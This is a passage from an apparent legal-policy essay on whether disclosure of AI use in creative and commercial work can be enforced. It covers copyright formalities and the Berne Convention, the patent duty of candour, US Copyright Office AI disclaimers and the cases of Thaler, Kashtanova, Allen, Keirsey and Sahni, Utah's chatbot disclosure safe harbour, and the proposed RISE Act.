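Sprigman proposed "new-style" formalities that would not bring back forfeiture. An owner who failed to register would keep the copyright, but anybody could use the work by paying a very low fixed royalty. Samuelson has asked the U.S. government for stronger incentives to register.

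Ginsburg, in *With Untired Spirits and Formal Constancy*, divides supporters of formalities into those who want to strip authors of rights to enlarge the public domain and those who want to improve the public record. She objects that the first approach hurts individual creators far more than corporate owners, since a freelance photographer has thousands of pictures and, unlike a film studio, no staff to file forms. She is much more favourable to notice, registration and the recording of transfers where their only role is to inform the public who claims what, because that helps authors find customers.

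Reformers can reply that a low royalty is a much milder penalty than losing all protection, and that filing online is easier than mailing copies to Washington. But the milder penalty still falls on people who forget, and a recent lawsuit offers some evidence about who they are.

The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading books from two pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 a work before costs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026). Under the court's definition, quoted in Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, the settlement covered a book only if its copyright was registered within five years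 of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

Many authors then discovered that their publishers had never registered their books. The Authors Guild's *Survey Results Detail Publishers' Failure to Register Authors' Copyrights* reports answers from more than 500 authors about more than 1,400 books. For 54% of the books, the author confirmed that the contract required the publisher to register the copyright. Authors answered the question about compliance for 864 books and said the publisher had not complied for 804 of them (93%).

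That 93% is not a failure rate, as the Guild itself says, because authors with a grievance were the most likely to answer. The Guild also did not check the contracts or establish which of the books Anthropic had downloaded. The survey does establish that the problem is not rare and not confined to older books, since 321 of the 804 books came out between 2019 and 2025.

The survey partly supports Ginsburg. The publishers were companies, some of them large, so having staff does not guarantee filing. A publisher that failed to register lost its own share of the money, but so did its authors, who had done nothing wrong and could do little about it afterwards. Cader (2025), in *Authors Have Questions*, reported that Macmillan had promised to fully compensate its affected authors, and the Authors Guild (2026) later asked publishers in general to pay for works they failed to register. Self-published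 authors had no publisher to ask, and Holloway notes in *Survey Suggests Many Publishers Still Fail to Register Copyright* that many of them also missed out.

AI statements would have the same problem, because the person who files the form may not be the person who knows the facts. A publisher's clerk may not know that the author drafted three chapters with a chatbot. Under a forfeiture rule, the author could lose the copyright because of the clerk's false declaration, or the publisher could lose its investment because the author said nothing. The settlement also suggests that people give little weight to distant benefits. Timely registration turned out to be worth about $3,000 a book, but a publisher skipping the paperwork in 2019 had no reason to expect that.

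### Whether Berne would allow an AI condition

Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention provides that authors' enjoyment and exercise of their rights "shall not be subject to any formality". According to Sprigman (2013), who disagrees with them in *Berne's Vanishing Ban on Formalities*, opponents of formalities treat this provision as decisive. The ban covers only foreign works, and each country may set whatever conditions it likes for works that originate there. This is why the United States can still require owners of American works to register before they sue. The treaty would also allow Congress to make copyright in American works, but not in works from other Berne countries, depend on a statement about AI use.

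Congress clearly could not deny the French illustrator a copyright until she files a statement about AI. It also could not grant her the copyright but bar her from suing until she files, because she can't exercise a right she can't enforce.

It is less clear whether punishing a false statement counts as a formality. Suppose registration is voluntary and she lies when she registers. A country that fines her for the lie has not required her to take any step. If it takes away her whole copyright, she is worse off than a compatriot who never registered, and she could argue that her rights now depend on the contents of a form. A penalty for fraud in a voluntary filing is probably not a formality, but a foreign government could reasonably argue that it is.

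Limits on what copyright covers raise much less difficulty than formalities do. The human authorship requirement is a limit of this kind, because it denies protection to an AI-generated picture of a forest whether or not anyone files a form. A court may also require a foreign plaintiff, like any other, to prove which parts of a picture she drew.

A country runs into trouble if it presumes that a work is AI-made until its owner says otherwise. The presumption is a rule of evidence if the owner can rebut it in court, for example with sketches, but it is in effect a formality if only a statement filed beforehand will do. Even as a rule of evidence, it fits poorly with Article 15(1) of the Berne Convention, under which courts must treat the person whose name appears on a work in the usual way as its author until someone proves otherwise.

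The United States already tests the limits of the Berne Convention by refusing statutory damages and attorneys' fees to copyright owners, including foreign ones, who register too late. The usual defence is that Berne never obliged any country to offer these extra remedies, so a country that does may attach conditions. AcaWiki's *With Untired Spirits and Formal Constancy*, a set of notes on Ginsburg's article, quotes her answer that the treaty does not distinguish between ordinary and extra remedies, since Article 5(2) refers to "the means of redress" in general. On her reading, the American rule was a breach from the start. The United States has nonetheless kept it for more than 35 years, though this is better evidence of other governments' reluctance to start a dispute than of the rule's legality. For a country that wanted foreign creators to disclose AI involvement, making these extra remedies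 depend on disclosure would be the easiest condition to defend, but it would influence only creators who might sue there.

Ginsburg does accept one true formality for foreign works. The treaty's minimum term is the author's life plus 50 years, and a country that grants a longer term may require owners to renew for the extra years. The United States could therefore require an AI statement as a condition of the last 20 years of its term, but by then the author, who knew whether AI was used, would have been dead for 50 years.

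### The patent applicant's duty of candour

Copyright formalities mostly required owners to do something, whereas patent law requires applicants to reveal facts that may hurt their applications. Anyone applying for an American patent must tell the Patent and Trademark Office what they know that bears on whether the invention deserves one, chiefly earlier patents and publications, which lawyers call prior art. The examiner has limited time to search, and the applicant may already have the most damaging document.

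Courts created the penalty. Gibson Dunn (2011) traces it to three Supreme Court cases that involved perjury and manufactured evidence. In one of them, decided in 1944, a company's lawyers had written an article praising its invention and persuaded a trade union president to sign it as his own. The penalty in all three was dismissal of the lawsuit. Over the following decades, lower courts extended the idea to ordinary failures to mention a document and made the penalty heavier. A patent owner found guilty of inequitable conduct could not enforce any of the patent's claims against anyone, even claims unrelated to the missing document, and could lose the right to enforce related patents too. This is forfeiture as the economic model defines it, and it produced two side effects that the model predicts.

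Defendants routinely accused patent holders of breaching the duty of candour, because they had little to lose by trying and success ended the case. Judges called the habit a plague, and the court in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* cited an estimate that 80% of patent infringement cases included the accusation.

Applicants protected themselves by disclosing too much. Jones Day's *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* (2011) describes them overloading the patent office with references, many of marginal relevance. An honest applicant could not predict which omission a court would later find suspicious, and listing one more document took almost no effort. As a result, a duty meant to inform examiners gave them too much to read. This is the closest historical parallel to boilerplate disclosure, and it arose among well-advised professionals who were trying to obey the rule.

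*Therasense* concerned test strips for measuring blood sugar. The patent depended on the claim that the strips could work on whole blood without a protective membrane. An earlier patent from the same company described such a membrane as optional "but preferably" used on live blood. The company told the American examiner that a skilled reader would not take this to mean the membrane was optional. Years earlier, its lawyers had told the European patent office that the membrane clearly was optional, but the company did not disclose this to the examiner. The trial court held the whole patent unenforceable.

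In May 2011 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, used the dispute to rewrite the test. Noonan (2011) sets out its main elements:

- The omitted fact must be one that would have led the office to refuse the claim if it had known.
- The accuser must show by clear and convincing evidence that the applicant specifically intended to deceive.
- Strong proof of one element cannot make up for weak proof of the other, as it could under the old "sliding scale".

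Even then, a judge must weigh whether it would be fair to make the patent unenforceable, according to Patently-O's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company (Fed. Cir. 2011) (en banc)* (2011).

Four judges dissented, objecting that the new standard departed from the court's precedents and from the patent office's Rule 56, which had a broader definition of what applicants must disclose. According to the National Law Review, the majority answered that Rule 56 was one of the main causes of the accusations. Both sides had a point. If applicants must disclose only information that would defeat their application, they have to judge for themselves what qualifies, and they are hardly neutral. But applicants who can be punished for omitting anything an examiner might want to see will submit everything, including material that is of no use to the examiner.

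When the case went back to the trial court, the judge applied the tighter standard and again found the patent unenforceable.

Congress, in copyright law, and the Federal Circuit, in patent law, both forgive omissions from applications unless they are knowing and important. This protects honest applicants, but it also makes dishonest ones less likely to be penalized.

### Omissions that anyone can see, and facts that nobody can

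The renewal data contain almost no evidence about lying, because compliance was easy to check and nobody gained by faking it. A reader could check for a notice by opening the book, and a publisher could check for a renewal in the Copyright Office's printed catalogue. The data measure how many people will take a small trouble to keep a right. They suggest that a disclosure condition attached to an optional registry would miss most works, however it affected the honesty of people who did register.

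One passage in the 1961 report concerns truthfulness. The Copyright Office considered the facts on its certificates generally reliable, but was less certain of them when the owner registered long after the work appeared, especially on the eve of a lawsuit. It proposed that a certificate should count automatically as evidence only if the owner had registered within a year of the work's appearance. The same reasoning applies to disclosing AI use. At publication, few creators know whether a picture will ever be worth fighting over, so admitting that AI generated the forest in it costs them little in expected licence fees. Once someone has copied the picture, its owner can see its full value and is more tempted to conceal the AI use.

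Patent applicants, by contrast, were required to disclose information that could hurt their own applications. It is impossible to know how far the duty made them do so, because documents they successfully hid don't appear in the file. But a defendant with enough at stake can find hidden prior art elsewhere, such as an old journal article in a library, and then only has to prove that the applicant knew of it and meant to conceal it. The evidence of undisclosed AI use, however, consists of drafts, prompts and account records held on the creator's computer or by the company that runs the AI system, so a defendant would have to make the accusation before seeing any proof. The result would likely be worse than with patents, because accusations would be just as easy to make and harder to settle, including against people who used no AI.

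The Federal Circuit kept one harsh rule. When an applicant commits an egregious act of deception, such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit, the court treats it as material without asking whether the patent would have issued anyway. Leaving a document out does not count. Lawmakers could likewise penalize lies heavily without frightening careful people into filing boilerplate. If a copyright form asked "Did AI generate any part of this work?" and required a signed yes or no, applicants who wanted to hide their AI use would have to make a false statement instead of leaving a blank, and forfeiture could apply to that answer alone.

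## Copyright registration in the United States: declaring AI material since 2023

Since March 16, 2023, applicants for copyright registration in the United States have had to declare AI material, but the application has no yes-or-no question about it. They enter the information in boxes that the Copyright Office designed for older purposes, such as registering new editions and translations. Perlmutter (2026), the Register of Copyrights, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* that more than 7,000 registrations included such a declaration. These records are the most direct evidence of how a disclosure condition for AI works in practice, but they cover only applicants who declared AI material.

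### What the applicant has to write

The U.S. Copyright Office didn't need a new law to make applicants declare AI material. Section 409 of the copyright statute lists what an application must contain, and its last clause lets the Register require any other information that bears on the making of the work or on whether copyright exists in it. The Office pointed out in its brief against Jason Allen that its forms had a space for "New Matter in This Version" as early as 1909. A translator has to exclude the original novel from the claim, and a musician who samples a track has to exclude the sample. The 2023 guidance put AI-generated material in the same category.

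Applicants must exclude AI material only if the work contains more than a *de minimis* amount, a legal term for something too trivial to matter. The test is how creative the AI material is, not how much of it there is. Copyright requires very little creativity from humans, so the threshold is low. A single AI-written stanza in a long book can exceed it, while using software to correct the spelling on all 300 pages does not. The Office conceded in Allen's case that harder cases may arise.

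For the illustrator with the AI-made forest, the steps in the U.S. Copyright Office guidance work out like this:

- She fills in the Standard Application, not the cheaper form for one author with one work.
- She names herself as the author. She must not list the AI system, or the company behind it, as an author or co-author.
- Under "Author Created" she describes her own contribution, such as the drawing of the car and the deer.
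- Under "Material Excluded" she describes the forest and says that AI generated it.
- If she can't tell what to exclude, she can simply state that the work contains AI-generated material, and an examiner will contact her.

Disclosing AI material takes a little more money and time than leaving it out, even before disclosure narrows the applicant's certificate. When Perlmutter testified, the Standard Application cost $65 and the short form $45. Correspondence with an examiner also takes time. In the first half of fiscal 2026, fully electronic claims that needed no correspondence took an average of 3.6 months, compared with 4.1 months for all claims.

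The duty also applies to people who registered before the guidance existed. *Copyright Registration for Works Containing AI-Generated Material*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that they should check whether they disclosed any AI material and correct the record if they didn't. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Makes AI Authorship Policy Official* (2023), someone with a pending application contacts the Office's Public Information Office, and someone who already has a certificate files a supplementary registration, which amends the public record. The supplementary registration costs another $100 and narrows the claim. Its only benefit is protection if the registration is challenged, so an owner who expects no lawsuit has little reason to file.

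### What an applicant risks by leaving it out

Finnegan, a law firm, warns clients that the Office may cancel the registration or an opponent may attack it in court. Cancellation depends on the Office finding out. The Office has about 450 full-time employees, not all of them examiners, to handle half a million applications a year.

Under section 411(b) of the copyright statute, an error in an application does not invalidate the registration in court unless the applicant knew of the error and the Register would have refused registration because of it. When a defendant alleges a knowing error, the judge must ask the Register whether it would have led to refusal.

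In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court decided what "knew" means. Unicolors, a fabric design company, had won a jury verdict against the clothing chain H&M for copying one of its patterns. Unicolors had registered that pattern in one application with 30 others, which the Office allows only if the owner published them all together. The application was wrong because Unicolors had reserved some of the designs for particular customers, but the company said it hadn't understood that this broke the rule. The Court held, six to three, that an honest mistake about the law excuses an error just as an honest mistake about the facts does. It added that judges need not believe every claim of ignorance, and may treat someone who deliberately avoided learning the rule as having known it.

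An illustrator who thought she owned an AI-generated forest because she had paid for the image generator could keep her registration certificate. A publisher whose lawyers file hundreds of applications a year would find it much harder to plead ignorance. That excuse should weaken as the guidance becomes better known, but the vague threshold for disclosure will always leave some room for it.

The other half of the test, whether the Register would have refused registration, looks easier for a defendant to prove. The Office says the statute bars it from registering a claim that includes material no human made, and it refused Allen's application on that ground. An owner could reply that the examiner would only have asked her to disclaim that material, and that she would have agreed.

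A copyright owner who loses her certificate still has her copyright. She could file a correct application and sue on the new certificate, but she would generally give up statutory damages and attorneys' fees for copying that had already begun. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 a work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Losing them comes close to forfeiture for an illustrator with small provable losses, while a studio with millions in provable losses would mostly lose time and bargaining power. The sanction is therefore harshest on those with the least money at stake, roughly the reverse of what a deterrent should do.

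Section 506(e) also makes it a crime to knowingly misstate a material fact in an application, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 but no prison term. Applicants certify that their answers are correct, so knowingly leaving the exclusion box blank could plausibly count, but prosecutions under this section seem to be almost unheard of. Facing a fine of that size and partial loss of protection, the illustrator in the earlier example would stay honest only if the chance of discovery were at least 82%.

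### Five applicants

Five well-known applications cover most of the combinations of candour and human contribution.

| Applicant and work | What the application said about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Thaler, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* | Named the AI system as sole author | No registration |
| Kristina Kashtanova, *Zarya of the Dawn* | Nothing | Full registration, later cut to the text and arrangement |
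| Jason Allen, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Nothing | No registration, after he declined a disclaimer |
| Kent Keirsey, *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Described the work as an arrangement of AI material | Registration for the selection and arrangement |
| Ankit Sahni, *Suryast* | Named the AI program as co-author | No registration |

Thaler fully disclosed that a machine had made the picture, and he was refused registration. The appeals court in Washington reasoned that the statute makes sense only if authors are people, since copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and certain rights pass to a widow or children. Thaler later argued that he was the author because he had built and run the machine, but the court declined to consider this because he had waived the argument at the Copyright Office. It is rare for an applicant to be bound by his own disclosure in this way, though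 Thaler had taken his position to test the law, not to earn money from the picture.

Kashtanova's failure to disclose AI use went unchallenged only briefly. Managing IP's *Why there's hope for AI users after Midjourney ruling* dates the full registration to September 2022 and the start of cancellation proceedings to October. Kashtanova described making the images by trial and error with hundreds or thousands of prompts. The Copyright Office didn't accept this as authorship, but it did accept that Kashtanova's own edits to individual images could be protected.

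Allen filed his application on September 21, 2022. When the examiner asked for his prompts, he described them only in general terms, saying that revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick. He did provide the unedited Midjourney image, and the examiner agreed that his later work in Photoshop added something creative. The Office offered to register that contribution, but he refused to disclaim the rest of the image, appealed twice within the Office and then sued. Even after the Office knew he had used AI, it depended on him for the details, and it never saw the prompts.

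Both applicants ended up no worse off than if they had declared the AI material at the start. Kashtanova got roughly the certificate that an honest application would have produced, and the Office offered Allen one on the same terms. Neither paid a fine, so in the economic model's terms the Office has so far applied a partial-loss rule with a fine of zero. That rule does not deter anyone who would lose sales by admitting AI use. The leniency was reasonable, since both filed six months before the guidance came out, and it is weak evidence of how the Office would treat someone who read the guidance and lied.

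Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, is the best example of how disclosing AI use can work in an applicant's favour. He started from a generated image, then repeatedly selected small areas and had the software regenerate them, about 35 times, until he liked the whole. The Office first refused to register the result, but reversed its decision after seeing a time-lapse video of the process. In January 2025 it registered the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-made pieces, but not the individual pieces themselves. Thaler was equally frank about using AI, but Keirsey had made choices that the law counts as authorship and had a provenance record to prove it.

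### Two lawsuits that could change what people must declare

Sahni's application shows how hard it can be to declare AI material honestly. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that he photographed a sunset over a building and used AI software to repaint the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. According to the complaint, quoted in PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026), he had already decided to include buildings, a sunset and a large area of sky, and where to place them. The Copyright Office refused registration several times because it found that the software had produced the expressive elements. Sahni sued in federal court in California on May 8, 2026 (*Suryast v. Perlmutter*).

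He presumably could register the photograph alone, but IP & Media Law Updates notes that it is unclear what he should exclude from the finished picture. The composition is his and he chose the style, but nobody owns the brushstrokes. An applicant who can't separate the human part from the AI part can't write an accurate disclaimer, even if she wants to, and a court would struggle to find that her statement was knowingly false.

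The narrower question in Allen's case is whether prompts can make someone an author. He argues that photographers get copyright even when luck shapes the picture, and that the U.S. Copyright Office holds AI users to a standard of control it has never applied to anyone else. The Office compares him to a collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. It also cites a single Midjourney prompt, for a pale green owl-shaped pitcher, that produced twelve quite different pitchers. It treats Allen's 624 attempts as evidence that he didn't control the result, because someone in control wouldn't need so many.

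Both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, but the Colorado court had not ruled as of July. A win for Allen would probably not bring him a certificate, because courts usually order the Office to reconsider the application instead. The same is true for Sahni, whose suit claims that the Office applied a blanket rule and ignored the facts of his case.

The rulings matter for honesty because applicants would lose much less by admitting AI use if careful prompting counted as authorship. The Office has left itself some room by saying in its brief that Allen's case doesn't concern the models released since early 2025, which let users revise an image step by step in plain English. Many people now make pictures this way, which looks more like Keirsey's method than Allen's.

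### Seven thousand declarations

The number of registrations with disclaimed AI material has risen fast since June 2023, when the U.S. Copyright Office knew of fewer than 100 claims involving generative AI. The Office counted "hundreds" of registrations by January 2025. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reports a total of more than 6,000 on April 21, 2026, and three weeks later Perlmutter put it at more than 7,000.

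The 7,000 registrations are a running total for the 38 months between the guidance and her testimony. At its usual rate, the Office would have received around 1.6 million applications in that time, so the share is about 0.4%. The recent share is higher. If the total was below 1,000 in January 2025, at least 6,000 of the registrations came in the next fifteen or sixteen months, or more than 4,500 a year. That is a little over 1% of the 415,780 claims the Office registered in fiscal 2025.

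That 1% still looks low. Image generators and chatbots have been cheap and popular throughout the period, and the threshold for declaring is easy to cross, since it covers any AI material that is more than trivial. If one in ten registrants should have declared AI material, about nine in ten of them did not. If the right figure is one in fifty, about half of them did not. Nobody has measured which figure is closer.

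Several things could keep the true figure low without any dishonesty:

- People who register are not a cross-section of people who create. Someone who generates a picture in ten seconds may see no point in paying to register it, and if AI made all of it there is nothing to register.
- Using AI for ideas, research, proofreading or minor retouching doesn't require a declaration, and these may be the commonest uses among professionals.
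- Applicants can register the version that existed before they added AI material, as officials have advised.
- The count leaves out applications that the Office refused or hadn't yet examined. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 created a backlog.
- One claim can cover hundreds of photographs or a whole series of news updates, so the share of claims is not the share of works.

Ignorance of the guidance could also account for part of any real shortfall. A novelist who files once every three years may never have heard of it. If she used AI and leaves the box blank, she makes a false declaration as this subject uses the term, but she hasn't lied, and section 411(b) is lenient toward unknowing errors.

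The growth in declarations is just as ambiguous. More people may be using AI, or a larger share of users may be admitting it, and the totals don't show which. *Copyright Office Releases Updated Version of Copyright Registration and Recordations Bulk Dataset* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026) announces a download of nearly all the Office's digital registration records. Researchers could now use these records to count AI disclaimers by year and type of work, and to see whether the same publishers declare AI in every book or in none. But the records contain what applicants typed, not the works. To estimate how often applicants leave AI material undeclared, researchers would have to check a sample of registered works for it, and the result would depend on how well detectors perform.

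### Has any registration fallen because of hidden AI use?

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists 44 replies on section 411(b) from the Register to judges in infringement suits between July 2009 and April 2026. Of these, 14 came after the AI guidance. None of the case names points to a dispute over AI, but the list doesn't give the subject of each dispute, so some could still have involved AI.

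The closest known parallel is *Oliver v. Meow Wolf*, in which an artist sued an arts company in New Mexico. In July 2023 the court invalidated her registration because she had knowingly failed to exclude material that somebody else had created. The same reasoning would apply almost unchanged to material made by an image generator. The process was also slow, as she sued in 2020 and the Register of Copyrights did not reply until February 2023.

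Delay explains part of the silence about AI. At least nine of the 14 replies since the guidance came in suits that began before 2023, so they almost certainly concern registrations older than the rule. Registrations from 2024 or 2025 have hardly had time to go through copying, a lawsuit and then an accusation.

But even this established procedure produces few replies. Perlmutter counted seven in two years, a period in which the Office would register around 830,000 claims at its fiscal 2025 rate. Not every challenge leads to a reply, because many suits settle and judges often want some evidence of a knowing error before they write to the Register. When the error concerns AI use, that evidence is usually on the owner's computer.

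Most of the ownership disputes over AI art that have made news concern works openly known to be AI-made. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a hugely popular cartoon character its creator made with seven prompts. The dispute is about who, if anyone, can own such a character, and nobody had to uncover the AI use first. Cases like this may settle the law of AI authorship without providing any evidence of how well the courts catch people who hide their use of AI.

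### Does the rule reward concealment?

The Copyright Office thinks honest applicants have no grounds for complaint, and in its brief it calls Allen's lost registration "a problem of his own making". In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Jacob Noti-Victor instead sees a systematic problem, which is that the incentive to hide AI use grows with the AI share of a work.

The five applications support his argument about incentives better than his argument about behaviour. By not disclosing the AI use, Kashtanova got a certificate for the entire book, at least for a few months, and was no worse off once it was discovered than if it had been disclosed from the start. But neither Kashtanova nor Allen tried to hide the AI use from the public, so their cases don't show that the copyright rule leads anyone to deceive an audience. A producer who does hide it may be more worried about customers than about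 the certificate.

Noti-Victor proposes copyright misuse as the remedy, a defence that judges developed against owners who abuse their rights. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's standard licence barred customers from writing competing programs for 99 years. The appeals court refused to enforce the company's copyright, even against a defendant who had never signed that licence, but said the company could sue again once it had ended the abuse.

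Treating hidden AI use as copyright misuse would penalize owners more severely than section 411(b), which affects only the certificate and the remedies that depend on it. If judges insisted that the misuse had to end, an owner could not escape by filing a corrected form and suing again the next week. The doctrine would also reach most foreign works, whose owners can sue in the United States without registering. But because owners can cure misuse, some might hide AI use until a dispute loomed and then disclose it. Defendants would also have an incentive to allege hidden AI use routinely, as they did with inequitable conduct in patent suits. The remedy increases the penalty for getting caught without making getting caught more likely, and the scarcity of section 411(b) replies suggests that the low chance of getting caught is the bigger weakness.

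Other critics object to what applicants must declare. Sng argues that the rule is both too broad and too narrow. An illustrator who lets AI fill in a few background trees has to declare them, even if no buyer would care. A novelist who takes the premise of every chapter from a chatbot but writes each sentence herself has nothing to declare, although many readers would want to know. The rule is based on what copyright protects, so it matches what the public wants to know about AI use only by coincidence.

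Cooper objects that a disclosure of this kind "discloses nothing". The Office's own examples partly support him. It told the Colorado court that "some preexisting material" is a good enough description of what an applicant excludes, and that it doesn't want a list of tools or the exact share that each produced. Anyone who finds "some images generated by AI" in the record of a 200-page picture book can't tell which images are free to copy. In the same brief, the Office defends disclaimers as a way to give courts, litigants and the public a reliable record of the author's contribution, but such a short phrase gives them little to rely on.

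The Office replies that it asks only for a brief, high-level statement, which is easy to supply and which it has long required for every kind of borrowed material. This is a weak answer to Cooper but a decent answer to the worry about honesty. Even a vague disclaimer reveals that a work contains AI material, which is what a concealer most wants to hide, and it gives a defendant a place to start investigating. A brief statement also suits honest applicants who don't remember which drafts contained AI-made elements. If the Office required applicants to identify and locate every such element, the record would be more useful, but more people would leave the box blank or make errors that opponents could use against them under section 411(b).

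Perlmutter told the Senate that the Office planned to issue more guidance on disclaimers later in 2026, including a supplement to the 2023 rules. A modest change would be to ask applicants for the kind of AI material and its rough location, such as "background of pages 4 to 9". A publisher or judge would learn far more from that than from "some artwork", and an illustrator could write it from memory.

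## Liability shields granted in return for disclosure

Utah gives businesses a legal protection for disclosing that they use AI, whereas an illustrator who discloses it loses part of her copyright claim. People are likely to be more willing to disclose AI use when it earns them a worthwhile benefit than when it reduces one, but Utah's protection is worth very little.

### Utah's shield against a small fine

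In 2024 Utah became the first American state with a law specifically about generative AI. The law originally required anyone in a licensed occupation to announce their use of AI at the start of every customer interaction. According to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025), the sponsor, state senator Kirk Cullimore, came to think this covered many businesses whose AI posed little danger. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) limited this requirement to sensitive exchanges and added the safe harbour as a counterweight.

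Under the safe harbour in section 13-77-104 of the Utah Code, a chatbot can disclose that it is generative AI, an AI assistant or "not human". *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) lists disclosure at the outset and disclosure throughout the conversation as alternatives, but the enacted text joins them with "and", so the chatbot must do both.

The shield covers only liability for breaching the disclosure duties. If a pharmacy's chatbot says in every message that it is AI and then recommends a dangerous dose, the pharmacy can still face every other claim available under Utah law. Another section of the same chapter stops businesses from defending a consumer protection case by blaming the AI. The shield therefore spares the business only a fine of up to $2,500 per violation and possible court orders to return what it earned and pay the state's legal costs.

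Suppose a clothing shop's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, and the shop must disclose that the chatbot is an AI only when a customer clearly asks. If 2% of customers ask and the chatbot wrongly tells 1% of them that it is human, the shop commits two violations a month and faces at most $5,000 in fines. If the state discovers 1% of violations, the expected fines are at most $50 a month, or half a cent per conversation. The safe harbour is worth having only if a permanent AI notice costs the shop less than that in lost business.

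A therapist whose chatbot advises patients must already disclose the use of AI at the start. The safe harbour only requires her to add a notice that stays visible, and it protects her against slips such as forgetting to disclose aloud at the start of a call.

Companies that fail to disclose probably face a low chance of being caught. Davis Polk notes that customers cannot sue under this law, so enforcement falls to the state's Division of Consumer Protection. Its director, Katie Hass, invited anyone who feels deceived by a chatbot to file a report, according to KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws*. But a customer who never learns that she was talking to a machine won't know to report it. The Division does not appear to have announced any fine under the disclosure sections. Even if every chatbot in Utah carried a notice, it would be hard to attribute that to the safe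 harbour, because notices cost little and many customers expect them.

### From "this is AI" to how the AI works

A second Utah law, on mental health chatbots, protects suppliers in return for much fuller disclosure. Gluck explains that a supplier has a defence if it wrote and followed a policy covering the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, testing, and the role of licensed therapists. The supplier must also keep documents on the underlying AI models, the training data, the handling of users' data, and its efforts to make the chatbot accurate and safe.

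Anyone looking at a chat window can see whether it carries an AI notice, but a patient cannot tell whether a description of training data is complete, and neither can most judges without expert help. The supplier also has to prove its defence after being accused, whereas the safe harbour stops the state's action over a missing notice altogether.

The RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers that publish documents of this kind a far larger protection, immunity from suits over errors in professional use. The immunity would apply only if the professional is licensed, as doctors and lawyers are, is bound by professional standards and exercises independent judgement. A patient who consulted the same chatbot at home could still sue the developer.

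The definition of "error" covers false, misleading or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", and any failure by the product to perform a claimed function. The immunity would therefore apply to many errors that a more careful developer would have prevented.

To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product and keep both up to date. The model card covers training data, tests and limitations, and the model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

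A developer's model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of its "industry peers", so if every company publishes vague cards, a vague card is enough. One unusually candid company could raise the standard for all of them, but it would bear the commercial cost and gain no extra immunity.

Developers may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing when they make it. The bill names no agency to review these justifications. The first person with a reason to challenge one would probably be an injured client's lawyer, who would have to argue that a passage she couldn't read was relevant to safety.

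A grace period and a causation requirement weaken the duty to update. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way for the product to fail. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its medical model confuses two drugs with similar names, and publishes nothing. A patient harmed on March 20 generally cannot sue, because the deadline has not passed. A patient harmed on April 10 can sue only if the missing update "proximately" caused the harm, meaning directly enough for the law to count it. She may have to show that her doctor would have read the update and chosen differently.

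A developer that hides a new defect loses immunity only for the harm its silence caused, which is close to the partial-loss rule in the economic model. If hiding the defect saves $1 million in sales and leads to $800,000 in successful claims, the developer profits from hiding it even if discovery is certain. If it instead lost a shield worth $10 million, a 10% chance of discovery would be enough to offset the $1 million.

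Two exclusions strengthen the deterrent. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and knowingly failing to disclose a dangerous defect could well qualify as either. It also does not bar state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Both exclusions depend on proof of what the developer knew, so they work best against companies whose staff put what they knew in writing.

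A false model card at launch could leave a developer with no immunity at all, because publishing a proper card is a precondition for it. But the bill does not state how serious an omission must be to remove immunity. If courts denied immunity over any omission, developers would disclose everything, useful or not, as patent applicants did before *Therasense*.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and it has not become law. Its planned effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

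The bill's sponsor, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, denies that it offers blanket immunity. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office argues that differing state liability rules discourage investment by exposing developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Professionals would remain responsible for their advice, and the published documents would help them decide which tools to trust.

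The objection is that developers would get too much protection in return for paperwork. Suppose a radiologist reasonably relies on an AI tool that misses a tumour, and nothing in the tool's model card suggested it would miss tumours of that kind. The radiologist was not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient gets no compensation. If the card had warned of the weakness, the radiologist would have been at fault for ignoring the warning, and the patient could have recovered damages. Victims would thus be worst off when the documents failed to mention the type of error that harmed them.

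Several large developers also publish model cards already, and some publish the principles their models are trained to follow, so the immunity would partly reward them for documents that already exist. The public would gain mainly from the disclosure of what companies still withhold, such as hidden instructions, the sources of training data and the guidance given to human raters. Defenders can fairly argue that publication is a better way to get this information than lawsuits, which take years and often end in confidential settlements, while a published card helps every user from the first day. That supports publishing the documents, but it doesn't establish that developers should get full immunity in return.

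### India makes platforms check what users declare

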